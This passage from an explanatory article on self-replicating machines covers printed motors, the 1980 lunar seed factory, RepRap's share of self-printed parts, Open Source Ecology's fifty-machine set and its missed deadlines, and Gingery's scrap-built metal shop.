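Ellery's experiments have focused on motors. His group first tried a simpler kind, in which wires of a shape-memory alloy contract when heated and turn a shaft. The wires cooled so slowly that the motor turned only about once per second. In the Space.com article, Ellery expected to have a fully printed electric motor within months, but his latest results, in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025), show that it took much longer. The group printed the rotor from plastic filament containing iron particles, made the permanent magnets by gluing powder together layer by layer, and built the coils from thin layers of copper. They then assembled the motor by hand.

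The motor ran poorly because the group could not pack enough turns of copper into the coils. The other printed parts were good enough for a much better motor. This is progress on a part that most self-copying machines have to import, but it does not yet show that a motor can be made from lunar materials. The filament was a commercial product, and copper is missing from both the 1980 list and the wiring materials in Ellery's slides.

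The vacuum tubes are further behind. *Extraterrestrial 3D Printing & In-Situ Utilisation To Sidestep Launch Costs*, a talk summary from the British Interplanetary Society, reports that Ellery's group had printed motor cores and tested neural network circuits, but says only that it "may be possible" to make the tubes from the same materials.

Another group has tried to avoid electronics almost entirely. In *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication*, Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues (2025) made a motor, a solenoid (a coil that pulls a plunger) and a mechanical memory on a desktop 3D printer. One version of the memory works like the paper roll in a player piano, with holes that switch a motor on and off. Another stores instructions as plastic bumps, at 1,639 bits per gram. The bumps could hold the instructions for a few parts, but at that density the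 description of the 1980 seed would weigh 166 tonnes, more than the seed itself.

### What people have tested

Engineers have tested several of the individual steps on Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath reported success in early trials that used an electric field to separate the minerals in simulated lunar soil. Metzger and colleagues describe field tests on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010, which included digging and paving robots and processing plants that extract oxygen from soil. Carleton University lists a 2024 paper from Ellery's group on a reactor for extracting aluminum.

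Metzger and colleagues allowed 0.35 tonnes for their first excavators, compared with 4.4 tonnes for the mining robots in the 1980 design. But their first plant takes in only about 20 kilograms of soil an hour, while the 1980 factory needed more than 450, so most of the difference in weight comes from handling less soil.

The rest of the design, including the hydrogen recycling, the lunar chip plant and all the growth rates, exists only as calculated estimates. No one has built a production line that turns soil into a finished machine, even on Earth with people to help. As a first milestone, the 1980 team proposed a robot arm that assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts. The copy would then have to build another to prove that it could also reproduce, which the team called the "Fertility Test."

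### Who would run and repair it

The most speculative assumption in 1980 was that computers could run the factory. A mining robot would have to find its way across ground that it kept changing, tell a boulder from a shadow and judge whether a route was safe. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that this would take artificial intelligence beyond the state of the art. W. David Carrier, whose plan for lunar strip mining the team had adapted, doubted that a front-end loader could work automatically. The team disagreed and proposed giving the robot an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. The system would hold about 10,000 facts about digging.

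Freitas and Zachary pointed to a factory that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open, where robots would help make other robots. It would open with about 100 supervisors and expand over five years to 200 workers, less than a tenth of the number in an ordinary factory with the same output. This was good evidence that machines could do routine production, but people still had to do the work that the machines could not.

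Computing has since removed much of this difficulty. The seed's 272 billion bits of storage come to 34 gigabytes, less than many phones hold, and programs that interpret images and plan tasks are now common. But robots would still have to carry out the repairs. In the 1980 design, the acid process for extracting metals has 34 units and at least 111 valves, and it uses hydrofluoric acid, which attacks ordinary pipes. Robots would have to fix burst pipes and jammed valves in a vacuum, surrounded by abrasive dust, and repair each other as well. No robot crew has yet kept a whole factory running for years without human maintenance.

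People could control the robots from Earth instead. Signals take about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so Metzger and colleagues suggested that operators work in a simulation while the robots copy their movements. That might be practical for the 60 robots in their slower plan. The 100,000 robots in the faster plan would require a larger workforce on Earth than most manufacturing companies have, so that plan depends on the robots learning to work alone.

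## RepRap: a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts

Most of the lunar factory designs exist only on paper, but thousands of people have built a RepRap. The name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper"; rapid prototyping is an older term for 3D printing. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started the project in 2004. He wanted a machine that could make useful objects as well as most of the parts for a copy of itself. 3D printers then cost $50,000 or more, according to Assembly's *A Factory in Every Home*, and Bowyer expected the price to fall as the machines multiplied.

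He took the idea from biology. Earlier designers had mostly aimed for full closure, but *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), the project's main paper, points out that almost no living thing achieves it. Clover, for example, needs bees to carry its pollen and rewards them with nectar. Bowyer divided the work between people and printers in a similar way. Printers can make accurate parts without tiring but are poor at assembling them, while people are dexterous but inaccurate. The printer would therefore make a kit of parts for a person to assemble. In return, the person could print other things, perhaps saving money on household goods.

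Bowyer gave the design away under a free software license that requires people who improve it to publish their improvements. He compared the plans to a flower's genes, which would spread less if the flower charged for copies. He told 3DSourced that press coverage in 2005 and 2006 attracted volunteers from several countries, though the project paid only him and Ed Sells, a doctoral student.

### How the printer works

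Bowyer chose printing over computer-controlled milling partly because milling requires large forces, so the machine needs a heavy, rigid base that would be hard to copy. A print head barely pushes on the part it is making. He ruled out printing methods that needed a laser or an inkjet head, since the printer probably could not make either. He settled on fused-filament fabrication, which builds objects from melted plastic, because amateurs could build the equipment cheaply and might later adapt it to several materials.

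Software on an ordinary computer cuts a 3D model into horizontal slices and plans a path that outlines and fills each one. A motor then pushes a plastic filament 3 millimeters thick into a heated brass tube, and melted plastic comes out of a nozzle half a millimeter wide. Two more motors move the nozzle over a flat bed to draw the first slice, which hardens as it cools. Another motor lowers the bed slightly, and the nozzle draws the next slice on top.

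The first version, called Darwin, was a cube about half a meter on each side, with a frame of steel rods joined by printed plastic brackets. It used about 60 watts. Getting good prints took a lot of adjustment, because 51 of the software settings affected quality and most of them depended on each other.

### What Darwin copied

The first Darwin's plastic parts came from a commercial printer in 2007. The following year Vik Olliver, a volunteer in Auckland, New Zealand, printed a new set of parts on a Darwin and built a second printer from them, as The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* reported. On 29 May 2008, in Bath, the second printer finished its first part, a belt tensioner that took 20 minutes to print.

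Sells designed Darwin's mechanical parts for his doctorate. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) reports that the plastic parts took about 100 hours to print and that Olliver spent another 20 hours on assembly. The materials and bought parts cost about £300.

The second printer worked as well as the first. This mattered because errors could have built up from one generation to the next, as they do in photocopies of photocopies. Each RepRap's printed parts are made from the same digital files instead of being copied from its parent's parts, and it has adjusting screws to correct its alignment. But a person has to measure the parts with calipers and turn the screws, so each new printer's accuracy depends on outside help.

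### What the 48 percent counts

The project's best-known figure is that Darwin could print 48 percent of its own parts, counted by number and excluding fasteners. The parts list in Sells's thesis totals 851 items, counting each complete motor or circuit board as one.

| Kind of part | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuts, bolts, washers and other fasteners | 618 |
| Printed parts | 112 |
| Rods | 39 |
| Electronics | 12 |
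| Molded pulleys | 7 |
| Motors, belts, springs, cable ties and other items | 63 |
| **Total** | **851** |

Of the 851 parts on the full list, 112 are printed, or 13 percent. Without the 618 fasteners, the share is 48 percent. Sells left the fasteners out because most were there to make the machine easy to modify during research, and glue could have replaced them. That would be reasonable for a glued printer, but the one Olliver built used many bolts.

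Even with fasteners excluded, small parts have a large effect on the figure. The list includes 25 cable ties, and replacing them with printed plastic clips would raise closure from 48 to 59 percent. Sells forecast that Darwin could reach 67 percent within about a year, and more than half of that increase would have come from replacing the cable ties.

Closure by mass was much lower. Chris Palmer, another RepRap developer, printed a set of Darwin parts for Open Source Ecology, a group that designs machines anyone can build. The parts weighed 931 grams, according to his log in Open Source Ecology's *HydraRaptor's Second Child*. The whole printer weighed about 14 kilograms, so the printed parts made up about 7 percent of its mass. Jones and colleagues report more plastic in the printed parts, 1,200 milliliters, which would make the share at most about 11 percent.

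The printed parts' share of the printer's value depends on the price put on printing time. Palmer's plastic cost $19.47, or 3 to 4 percent of the £300 total at the exchange rates of the time. If 100 hours of printing were also counted at £1 an hour, the share would be about 28 percent.

| Measure | Share that Darwin printed |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, with fasteners | 13% |
| Number of parts, without fasteners | 48% |
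| Mass | 7–11% |
| Value, counting only the plastic | 3–4% |
| Value, with printing time at £1 an hour | About 28% |

At 7 percent closure by mass, each kilogram of imported parts is enough for only about 1.08 kilograms of printer. A RepRap on the Moon would save very little freight, or none if the plastic also had to come from Earth. Even on Earth, owners usually buy their filament. Jones and colleagues thought that people with a small starch crop could make their own polylactic acid, a common plastic. The hardest step is drying the lactic acid to less than one part water in ten million, which the team did by heating it and passing dry nitrogen over it.

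### The parts it had to import

Darwin's vitamins included nearly every part that moved it, controlled it or got hot. Sells explained, for each kind of vitamin, why the printer could not make it.

| Vitamin | Purpose | Why Darwin could not print it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Move the nozzle and bed, and feed the filament | They need wire coils and magnets |
| Chips, sensors and circuit boards | Control the printer | They need conductors and semiconductors |
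| Steel rods | Support the frame and guide moving parts | Printed plastic was not hard or accurate enough |
| Drive belts | Carry motion from the motors | They need a flexible material |
| Heating wire, brass tube and nozzle | Melt the filament | They need special electrical or thermal properties |
| Nuts and bolts | Hold the parts together | They need strength and accuracy |

Darwin could print its own simple bearings, but they wore out quickly, so Sells attached most of them with a single bolt each to make them easy to replace. The printer also needed grease every week. Its other imports included a computer, a power supply and the 20 hours of human work.

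Sells expected new print heads for resin, flexible plastic and metal to take another two years to develop, and thought they could raise the share of its own parts the printer could make to 94 percent by number. The remaining 6 percent would still have included the motors, chips, cables and heating wire, which the printer needed to run.

In his own experiments with circuits, he pushed Wood's metal, an alloy that melts at about 70°C, from a heated syringe into channels in a printed plastic part. The metal hardened into working wires, but the printer still could not make the chips to connect to them. The wires would also have had to stay well away from the nozzle, which ran at 240°C for one common plastic.

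### Copying time, part by part

Palmer's log gives the printing time for each of the 109 parts in his set.

| Part | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner brackets | 8 | 2.75 | 22.0 |
| Diagonal brackets | 20 | 0.45 | 9.0 |
| Bed corners | 4 | 1.54 | 6.1 |
| Brackets for the bed motor and screws | 4 | 1.39 | 5.5 |
| Bracket for a nozzle motor | 1 | 3.94 | 3.9 |
| Carriage for the print head | 1 | 3.86 | 3.9 |
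| Other parts | 71 | 0.34 | 24.0 |
| **Total** | **109** | **0.68** | **74.5** |

These times are calculated and leave out the rafts, the throwaway layers under each part that help prevent warping. Palmer estimated the total with rafts at about 100 hours, the same as Sells's figure. Eight of his 117 prints failed. He had meant to use a Darwin, but experiments to make its extruder more reliable took too long, so he printed the parts on HydraRaptor, a machine of his own.

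Copying a printer takes 100 hours of printing and 20 of assembly, or about a week. If every printer had only made copies of itself, and there had been enough people and non-printed parts, four printers could have become 4,500 in a little over ten weeks. Jones and colleagues estimate that the real population took about two and a half years to grow from four to 4,500, doubling roughly every three months.

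Even that growth was only partly due to printers copying themselves. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of the 4,500 were true RepRaps rather than "RepStraps", machines made by other methods that could print RepRap parts. Sells estimated that more than 1,000 Darwins existed by early 2009, and largely credited a company that sold kits. Some printers did spread as Bowyer had planned. The first complete set of parts sold by a RepRap owner to would-be builders went to buyers in Toronto, who paid with a case of beer.

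### Later designs

The second version, Mendel, weighed 7 kilograms, half as much as Darwin, and had nearly twice the printing space. Its materials cost about €350, compared with €500 for Darwin. Jones and colleagues again put closure at 48 percent by number of parts, excluding fasteners, or 57 percent if the builder replaced the ball bearings with simpler ones.

In three student projects at the University of Bristol, Goudswaard, Hicks and colleagues used a lower figure, 38 percent, as Mendel's starting point, also counting parts by number and excluding fasteners (*Realisation of Self-Replicating Production Resources Through Tight Coupling of Manufacturing Technologies*, 2017). The two groups may have counted different versions or grouped parts differently, so small differences between published figures mean little.

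Mendel's most popular variant was a simpler one by the Czech developer Josef Prusa. In *Additive manufacturing with RepRap methodology*, Romero, Guerrero and colleagues built a modified version and found that the printed plastic parts connecting the motors to the vertical screws could not stand heavy use, so they replaced them with aluminum ones. Another variant, MendelMax, came out in 2011 with an aluminum frame that cost slightly more but was stiffer and easier to assemble. Both changes improved the printer but required more metal from outside.

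A few developers instead tried to increase the share of printed parts. In 2015 one known as Revar released Snappy, a printer whose plastic frame snaps together from small printed pieces. Printed gears and toothed racks replace some of the belts and bearings. Hackaday reported that 73 percent of Snappy was printable but did not say how Revar had measured this. One reader pointed out that adding ten times as much useless plastic would raise the figure to 96 percent.

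The Bristol students also reached 73 percent closure by number of parts, excluding fasteners, with a machine called Bertha. They added a milling tool so that Bertha could cut its own frame from fiberboard, because printing large pieces was slow and often failed. This made the frame much cheaper, but the machine still needed motors, electronics and sheets of fiberboard from outside. Goudswaard and colleagues warned that printing electronics might not raise closure at all, because each added tool brings more parts to make.

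### Why the number of printers grew but closure did not

Bowyer expected RepRap to evolve as dogs have, with people choosing and copying the changes they liked, but they chose mostly for price and print quality. Hackaday wrote in its article on Snappy that the goal of self-replication "fell by the wayside" around 2011, and that the aim now seemed to be a printer with the best profit margin.

Snappy's costs show why. According to readers' comments on Hackaday, it needed about $300 of bought parts, close to 2 kilograms of plastic and at least 100 hours on an existing printer. A complete kit for another printer cost €350 in Europe, a little under $400 at the time. With plastic at $20 a kilogram, Snappy's builder would have saved only about $50, less than 50 cents per hour of printing. Other readers pointed out that metal guides from a shop cost a few dollars and were more accurate than printed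 ones, and that frames of aluminum or laser-cut plywood were cheaper and better.

Factories also had a large advantage in speed. Sells compared an injection molding machine that makes 10,000 combs an hour with an imaginary machine that makes one comb and one copy of itself a day. After 18 days, the imaginary machines would be making combs faster than the molding machine. But each new RepRap also needs motors, electronics and 20 hours of labor, and the supply of all three would have to double as fast as the number of printers. Factories that could supply that many motors cheaply could also make the plastic brackets.

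RepRap's free license helped factories as much as hobbyists, because a company could use the design without owning a RepRap. The plans could therefore spread much faster than the printers could copy themselves. Jones and colleagues mention two early companies, Bits From Bytes in Britain and MakerBot in the United States, whose printers had laser-cut parts. By 2025, larger manufacturers such as Creality and Bambu Lab were selling assembled printers for a few hundred dollars, which left little financial reason to print one at home.

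The project survives as a community of enthusiasts. RepRap's website claims that most of the world's 3D printers descend directly or indirectly from its designs. It names John Mulac's Mulbot, a mostly printed 3D printer, and Mike Jeffs's ReprapMJ as examples of the state of the art. Olliver is now working on RepRapMicron, an attempt to apply the same idea on a much smaller scale.

### Whether RepRap is a replicator

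RepRap's website still calls the printer "self-replicating" because it makes "a kit of itself". Critics object that a printer does not copy itself if people have to buy its motors and put it together. A person with a lathe can also make some of the parts for another lathe, but few people would call a lathe a replicator.

Bowyer and his colleagues answer that RepRap never needed full closure. Jones and colleagues call it an "assisted" self-replicating machine, meaning it has some of the systems needed to copy itself but relies on people for the rest. They argue that most living things are assisted too. Sells adds that animals can make only about half of the 20 amino acids they need and must get the others from food. He also replies that nobody designed the lathe to make as many of its own parts as possible.

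The comparison with living things is weaker than it sounds. A person has to assemble a new RepRap, whereas a bee only carries pollen and does not assemble the new clover plant. An animal's food supplies raw materials, but a RepRap's owner has to supply finished motors and chips, which are more like organs than amino acids. The definition of "assisted" self-replication is also very broad, since a machine can qualify with only one of the systems needed to copy itself.

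The project's stronger early claims invited some of this criticism. In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, Bowyer (2006) wrote that the machine, if successful, would be a von Neumann Universal Constructor, able to reproduce itself "like a biological cell". Three years later, Sells wrote more cautiously that it was ambiguous to say that RepRap self-replicates, and that it still needed outside power, materials, computing and assembly. He also accepted that a machine able to make all its own parts might be impossible.

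No RepRap has made a complete working copy of itself alone, so the critics are right if that is what replication means. Bowyer's approach can still be useful where people are available and vitamins are cheap. Goudswaard and colleagues suggest judging such a machine by whether it can turn local materials into parts that are hard to get locally. By that standard, the same printer could be valuable in a remote village that can get plastic and motors but not brackets, and pointless near a hardware shop that sells them.

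## Open Source Ecology's fifty machines

Open Source Ecology, the group for which Chris Palmer printed his Darwin parts, is trying to design fifty machines that work together, whereas the RepRap project concentrated on one. Its founder, Marcin Jakubowski, calls the fifty machines the Global Village Construction Set and says they are enough to build a small civilization with modern comforts. He publishes the plans free online so that anyone can build, repair or change the machines.

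Jakubowski came to the idea through farming, according to a 2025 profile by the journalist Tiffany Ng on the website of FPSA, a food-industry trade association. After finishing a doctorate in physics in 2003, he bought a tractor and started a farm in Missouri. The tractor kept breaking down, and he had to pay the manufacturer, John Deere, even for repairs he knew how to do himself. He soon went broke and decided to build his own equipment. The first machine in the set was a brick press, completed in 2007 according to Open Source Ecology's *Machines*. He announced the full set in a lecture the following year.

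Jakubowski's 2011 plan, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Open Source Ecology*, describes a village of about 200 people that makes all its technology from local resources. The village may trade with the outside world, but Jakubowski considers it poor design to rely on trade for essentials such as food and energy. Open Source Ecology's *Global Village Construction Set* also allows "exotic imports" such as coffee, bananas and, at first, advanced semiconductors.

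### The list and the shared engine

| Group | Machines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17 | Welder, induction furnace, 3D printer |
| Agriculture | 13 | Tractor, seeder, baler, bakery oven |
| Energy | 11 | Power Cube, steam engine, wind turbine |
| Habitat | 5 | Brick press, sawmill, cement mixer |
| Materials | 2 | Aluminum extractor, bioplastic extruder |
| Transportation | 2 | Car, truck |

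Jakubowski admitted in 2011 that nobody could know whether these were the right fifty machines until someone had built them all and used them together. No one has done so, and the list has changed over the years.

Many of the machines share parts, and the most important is the Power Cube, a portable unit whose engine-driven pump sends oil through hoses to whatever machine needs power. There the oil turns a hydraulic motor or pushes a piston. Ng lists a brick press, a sawmill, a car, a milling machine and a bioplastic extruder among the machines it can run. A village could therefore own many more machines than engines, as long as it did not need to run them all at once. It would also have only one kind of engine to maintain, an advantage that Popular Science's *You Built What?!* (2013) emphasizes.

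Sending the engine's power through a pump and a motor wastes some fuel. If each passes on 85 percent of the power it receives, only about 72 percent of the engine's output does useful work.

### The tractor and the brick press

The tractor, LifeTrac, has a frame of four-inch-wide steel tubes. Its loader arms are made from the same tubes and can lift up to four tons, according to Popular Science. Jakubowski described it to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) as essentially a box with a hydraulic motor on each wheel. Oil carries the power to the wheels, so the tractor needs no gearbox or driveshaft. The builder cuts and joins the steel but buys the engine, pump, wheel motors, valves, hoses and tires.

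Ng reports that the tractor costs $12,000 to build, while a commercial one averages about $120,000. The gap would probably be smaller between machines of equal size and quality, since commercial tractors include large models with enclosed cabs and warranties. Adding the cost of labor would not close the gap. Jakubowski says he once built a tractor in six days, and around the end of 2012 Open Source Ecology reported that six to eight people could build a machine in one to four days, given complete instructions. That is 6 to 32 person-days, or about $1,000 to $5,000 at $20 an hour.

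Learning takes much longer. Andrew Spina, an early enthusiast, spent five years building versions of the tractor and Power Cube. He wanted to understand his tractor well enough to maintain it, so the time was not wasted, but few farmers could spare five years.

The brick press has attracted the most interest. A hydraulic piston squeezes damp soil into a dense block in a steel chamber, then pushes the block out. Jakubowski says he has pressed 5,000 bricks in a day, or about eight a minute over ten hours. In 2012 his group built a complete press in one day.

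James Slate, a Texan IT worker who had taken some mechanics classes in high school, was one of the first outsiders to copy the press. He downloaded the plans, built the press and started a business selling bricks. Jakubowski knew nothing about it until Slate sent him a picture, which he first thought was a doctored photo of his own machine. Slate's press is the best evidence for the project, because a stranger with little training built a useful machine from the instructions alone. The group counted six independent copies around 2013. Aurélien Bielsa built another in a French village in 2018 to make bricks for his family's house.

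The total number of copies is uncertain. Ng writes that enthusiasts in Chile, China, Turkey and elsewhere had built more than 110 machines within a few years of the launch. Around the end of 2012, Open Source Ecology knew of at least 62 prototypes in four countries, including its own. Open Source Ecology's *NoVo Update 2025* says outsiders made 12 copies of the group's heavy machines in its best year, after which momentum stalled.

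### How the machines would supply each other

Jakubowski calls the set recursive, meaning that some machines make parts or materials for others. The group says its fabrication tools can build all the other machines. If so, those tools would be a seed factory for the village, with people doing the assembly.

| Machines | What they would supply | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Induction furnace | Molten steel | Scrap, electricity, heat-resistant lining |
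| Metal roller, rod and wire mill | Sheet, bars and wire | Metal from the furnace |
| Torch table, ironworker, welder | Plates and frames | Sheet and bars, welding supplies |
| Multimachine (a combined lathe, mill and drill) | Motor parts, shafts | Bearings, cutting tools, copper wire |
| Circuit mill | Circuit boards | Copper-coated sheets, chips |
| Aluminum extractor | Aluminum from clay | Chemicals, electricity |
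| Bioplastic extruder, 3D printer | Plastic parts | Raw plastic made from plants |

The induction furnace, which melts metal by driving electric currents through it, comes first in the chain for steel. Without it, every tractor frame starts as steel from a commercial mill. A former apprentice who worked with the group in 2021 named the furnace as perhaps the greatest bottleneck among the parts not yet prototyped, in the forum thread *Is OSE GVCS (Global Village Construction Set) dead?*

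Running the furnace would also take a lot of electricity. Melting a tonne of steel this way takes roughly 550 kilowatt-hours. A 6-kilowatt solar array, the size on the group's houses, might produce 25 kilowatt-hours on an average day, so it would need about three weeks to generate enough for one tonne.

Even the complete set would depend on scrap, since none of the fifty machines smelts iron ore. The list also has no machine for making cement, glass, rubber or ball bearings. The group expects the fifty to build whatever other industries need. In its example, the multimachine makes motors for vacuum pumps, which are used with the construction machines to create clean rooms for making semiconductors. The example omits nearly all the equipment that would go inside them.

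For now, the vitamins in these machines include engines, hydraulic pumps and motors, valves, bearings and electronics. The list of fifty machines includes a steam engine and a hydraulic motor, which could eventually replace the bought engines and hydraulic motors. The hydraulic motor would be hard to make well, because oil leaks past the moving parts unless the gaps are only a few hundredths of a millimeter wide. The Power Cube thus simplifies the other machines by moving much of the difficult manufacturing into parts that the builder has to buy.

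### Promises and results

In mid-2011 Jakubowski planned to finish all fifty machines by the end of 2012, building three prototypes of each. He called the goal "quite doable" because the group was repackaging proven technology instead of inventing anything. The timetable has since slipped by 16 years.

| Date | Promise | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2011 | All 50 by the end of 2012 | 1 full release, 8 prototypes |
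| November 2012 | Same deadline, less than two months away | 15 of the 50 built |
| About the end of 2012 | 4 prototypes a month by March 2013 | At least 62 prototypes, including repeats |
| April 2018 | Continued development | 18 of the 50 prototyped |
| 2025 | All 50 by the end of 2028 | First house for sale |
| May 2026 | No newer deadline | House design certified as open hardware |

A Bloomberg Businessweek article quoted in Isegoria's *The Post-Apocalypse Survival Machine Nerd Farm* (2012) gives the count of 15, and Open Source Ecology's *OSE Current Status* gives the count of 18. If both are right, the group added only three machines to its total in more than five years. It may have added fewer, because its examples of the 18 include houses and a greenhouse, which are not on the list of fifty.

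The group also described the set as "about 1/3 done" in 2018. It seems to have counted prototypes, since eighteen out of fifty is 36 percent. By its own standard, a machine is complete only when other people can build it and run a business with it. Judging by the group's records, including *GVCS State of Completion*, far fewer machines have come close to that.

| Stage | Machines from the list of fifty |
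|---|---|
| Prototype | Up to 18 by April 2018 |
| Computer model available | 8 |
| Finished build guide | 5: tractor, brick press, soil pulverizer, Power Cube, 3D printer |
| Used together to build a house | 3: tractor, brick press, soil pulverizer |
| Built by a named outsider | 3: brick press, tractor, Power Cube |

The list of computer models may be out of date, since its newest version numbers are from 2020. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Open Source Ecology's recent website, *The Future Is Open Source*, which advertises "50 machines designed."

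The latest dated result is for a house, the fourth version of the group's Seed Eco-Home, which the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA) certified on 1 May 2026 (OSHWA, *Seed Eco-Home*, 2026). The certification covers whether people may freely study, copy and change the design, not how well the house performs.

### Why progress slowed

Lack of money is one explanation. *Make* magazine reports that the project received a $100,000 grant for six prototypes, a $360,000 fellowship and $63,000 from a Kickstarter campaign. These come to $523,000. Jakubowski writes in *The Open Source Industrial Revolution* that the project also had about 500 small donors by 2013. His 2011 plan called for $750,000 in materials for 150 prototypes, and perhaps $4 million in total.

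The group therefore raised more than two-thirds of its lower estimate but prototyped only about a third of the machines. The estimate itself was the bigger problem, because the group now expects each machine to cost about $1 million. That includes about $10,000 for a first prototype, $100,000 to prepare the design for production, and $1 million to develop a business around it. The 2011 plan had allowed $15,000 per machine for prototypes, or $80,000 if the total reached $4 million. The new figure is also rough, since the group's main example is the house, which has cost about $1 million to develop.

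Some of the early publicity was even more optimistic. The web page for Jakubowski's (2011) TED talk, *Open-sourced blueprints for civilization*, put the starting cost of a self-sustaining village at $10,000, less than the cost of the materials for one of his tractors.

A shortage of skilled people also slowed the work. In 2011 Jakubowski had five people on site, including two visitors, and wanted 6 to 8 permanent members by the end of the year. He relied on unpaid volunteers because he thought this would attract the most committed people. Of about a hundred offers of remote help with design, only 3 to 5 percent produced anything useful. Many outside contributors came to the farm for a few weeks at a time, so they had little chance to learn a machine's design and then improve it. The group has replaced these short visits with a four-year program to provide continuity.

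The lack of finished instructions made it harder for outsiders to take over. Jakubowski wrote in 2011 that testing and documenting a machine well enough for others to copy was much more difficult than building a prototype. Slate's press shows how useful good plans can be, but the group has completed build guides for only five of the fifty machines. Software volunteers can test each other's changes almost for free, while someone testing a new tractor part has to buy steel and weld it. The group says it doesn't yet work the way Linux developers do because of the cost of materials and coordination.

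Open Source Ecology's *The Bigger Picture of OSE* blames the loss of momentum on the difficulty of turning prototypes into products, the even greater difficulty of teaching skills, and a "scarcity mindset." The first two explanations fit the record well. The third is hard to test, and people had practical reasons to lose interest. One poster in the forum thread argued that adapting a mass-produced machine will always be cheaper than making one. For example, anyone who needs a mill for grinding can put ball bearings in an ordinary cement mixer.

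Another poster blamed poor leadership and a loss of focus, saying the group had turned from engineering to building a community. The former apprentice disagreed, saying it was still devoted to engineering, "maybe even to a fault," but thought better organization would encourage more people to take part. The apprentice also doubted that the project had enough momentum to meet its timetable.

### Houses to pay for machines

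Much of that engineering now goes into houses. The Seed Eco-Home is a modular house with solar panels, and the group plans to fund the remaining machines with the profits from selling it. In late 2025, Open Source Ecology's *Introducing the Future Builders Academy* set a target of 24 trainees who could build 50 homes a year and bring in $5 million in net revenue. Open Source Ecology's *Future Builders Enterprise Track* (2026) describes another program, which trains people to start businesses that sell house modules to the group.

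At $100,000 a house, the group would have to sell 500 houses to raise the $50 million it needs for the machines, which would take ten years at fifty a year. To raise the money from houses alone between the start of 2026 and the end of 2028, it would have to sell about 167 a year, though it also hopes for income from other products and donations. In 2025 it had just put its first house on the market and planned to build six that year. Once it had raised the money, it would still have to design and test the machines.

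Selling houses could be a sensible way to fund the work, but it also competes for the founder's time. Jakubowski made all but two of the entries in the wiki's *All public logs* for 24 to 27 January 2026. The entries cover housing, training, energy costs and Shakespeare, but not the induction furnace or the aluminum extractor. This is a small sample, and the logs leave out ordinary edits to existing pages, but they suggest that the project still depends heavily on one person.

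The remaining machines are also harder to build than the early ones, most of which were welded steel frames with bought hydraulics. In 2011 Jakubowski estimated that a simple auger would cost $500 in materials, while one prototype for extracting aluminum from clay would cost more than $50,000. Extra money and volunteers could speed up this work, but it also needs people who understand chemistry, furnaces and power electronics. At the group's first-decade pace of 1.8 machines a year, all fifty would have reached the prototype stage only in about 2036, even if the last ones had been as easy as the first.

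### Cheap production and independence

The project has had modest success at cheap local production. People with basic workshop skills can build a brick press or tractor for far less than a commercial machine costs, and can repair it without a dealer. The advantage is greatest where labor is cheap, commercial machines are expensive, and steel and hydraulic parts are easy to get. But the group has not shown that its machines match commercial ones in output and reliability, which is one of its own requirements, and the rapid spread it expected has not yet happened. Small workshops also have higher costs for many other products, so a village that can build a cheap tractor could not necessarily make all its goods cheaply.

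The group is much further from making a village independent of outside industry. None of its five finished build guides is for a machine that makes metal, motors or electronics. A village with all five machines could press bricks, plow fields and print plastic parts, but would have to keep buying steel and vitamins. If those supplies stopped, the machines' shared design would help for a while, because people could move a working Power Cube between machines and take spare parts from broken ones. Eventually the last pumps and engines would wear out, and the village could not make new ones.

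## A machine shop that copies itself

A village like the one Open Source Ecology plans would need a machine shop with tools such as lathes, mills and grinders to make its own pumps and engines. Machinists have long observed that a shop can make any part of itself, given steel and enough time. Amateurs have tested this by hand. Carl Feynman, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers and robots, has proposed replacing the machinist with robot arms and AI.

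### David Gingery's shop from scrap

David Gingery, an American machinist, wrote seven books that take a beginner from scrap aluminum to a working shop. The collected edition, *Build Your Own Metal Working Shop From Scrap*, starts with a charcoal furnace for melting metal. The reader then builds a lathe, which spins a part against a cutting tool, followed by a shaper and a milling machine, which cut flat surfaces. The last three projects are a drill press, a dividing head for rotating parts by exact angles, and a brake for bending sheet metal.

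The builder carves wooden patterns, packs damp sand around them and pours molten aluminum into the hollows they leave. The builder must finish the first castings with files and scrapers, but can soon use the half-built lathe to help make its remaining parts. Gingery writes in *The Metal Lathe* that the finished lathe can hold work up to 12 inches long.

vtsteam (2013), in *Gingery Lathe and Accessories*, describes building this lathe in 2002 and 2003 with no experience of machine work. He made the furnace from a Christmas popcorn tin lined with fireclay and sand. The lathe's sliding parts run on rails called ways, which he made from bought steel plate. He spent about eight hours scraping the ways and the bed beneath them flat, checking them against a new carpenter's level. The motor came from a scrapped clothes dryer and some of the belts from vacuum cleaners.

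The project, including a milling attachment he designed, occupied vtsteam for one winter. He cast a rough table for the attachment, fitted it to the lathe and milled it flat with a cutter on the lathe. The lathe had made part of a more capable machine, but it still depended on a bought motor, steel and cutters.

Few people get that far. Ragan, in *Gingery-style homemade metal lathe builds*, guessed that barely one in a thousand owners of the books had even started the lathe. Hackaday's *The Best Gingery Lathe Video Series To Date* (2016) reported that another builder was still working on his after ten months.

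### How a rough machine makes a more accurate one

If every tool were less accurate than the one that made it, a self-copying shop would soon produce unusable parts. Machinists avoid this with methods whose accuracy comes from geometry rather than from the machine used to make the tool.

The best-known method makes flat plates. In the 1830s the English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth coated one iron plate with color, rubbed another against it and scraped away the high spots that the color marked. Two plates can fit perfectly when one is domed and the other hollow, so he matched a third plate to both, as he explains in a passage quoted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*. Let a, b and c be the heights of the domes on the three plates, with a hollow counted as negative. If every pair fits, then

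a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

The only solution is a = b = c = 0, so all three plates are flat.

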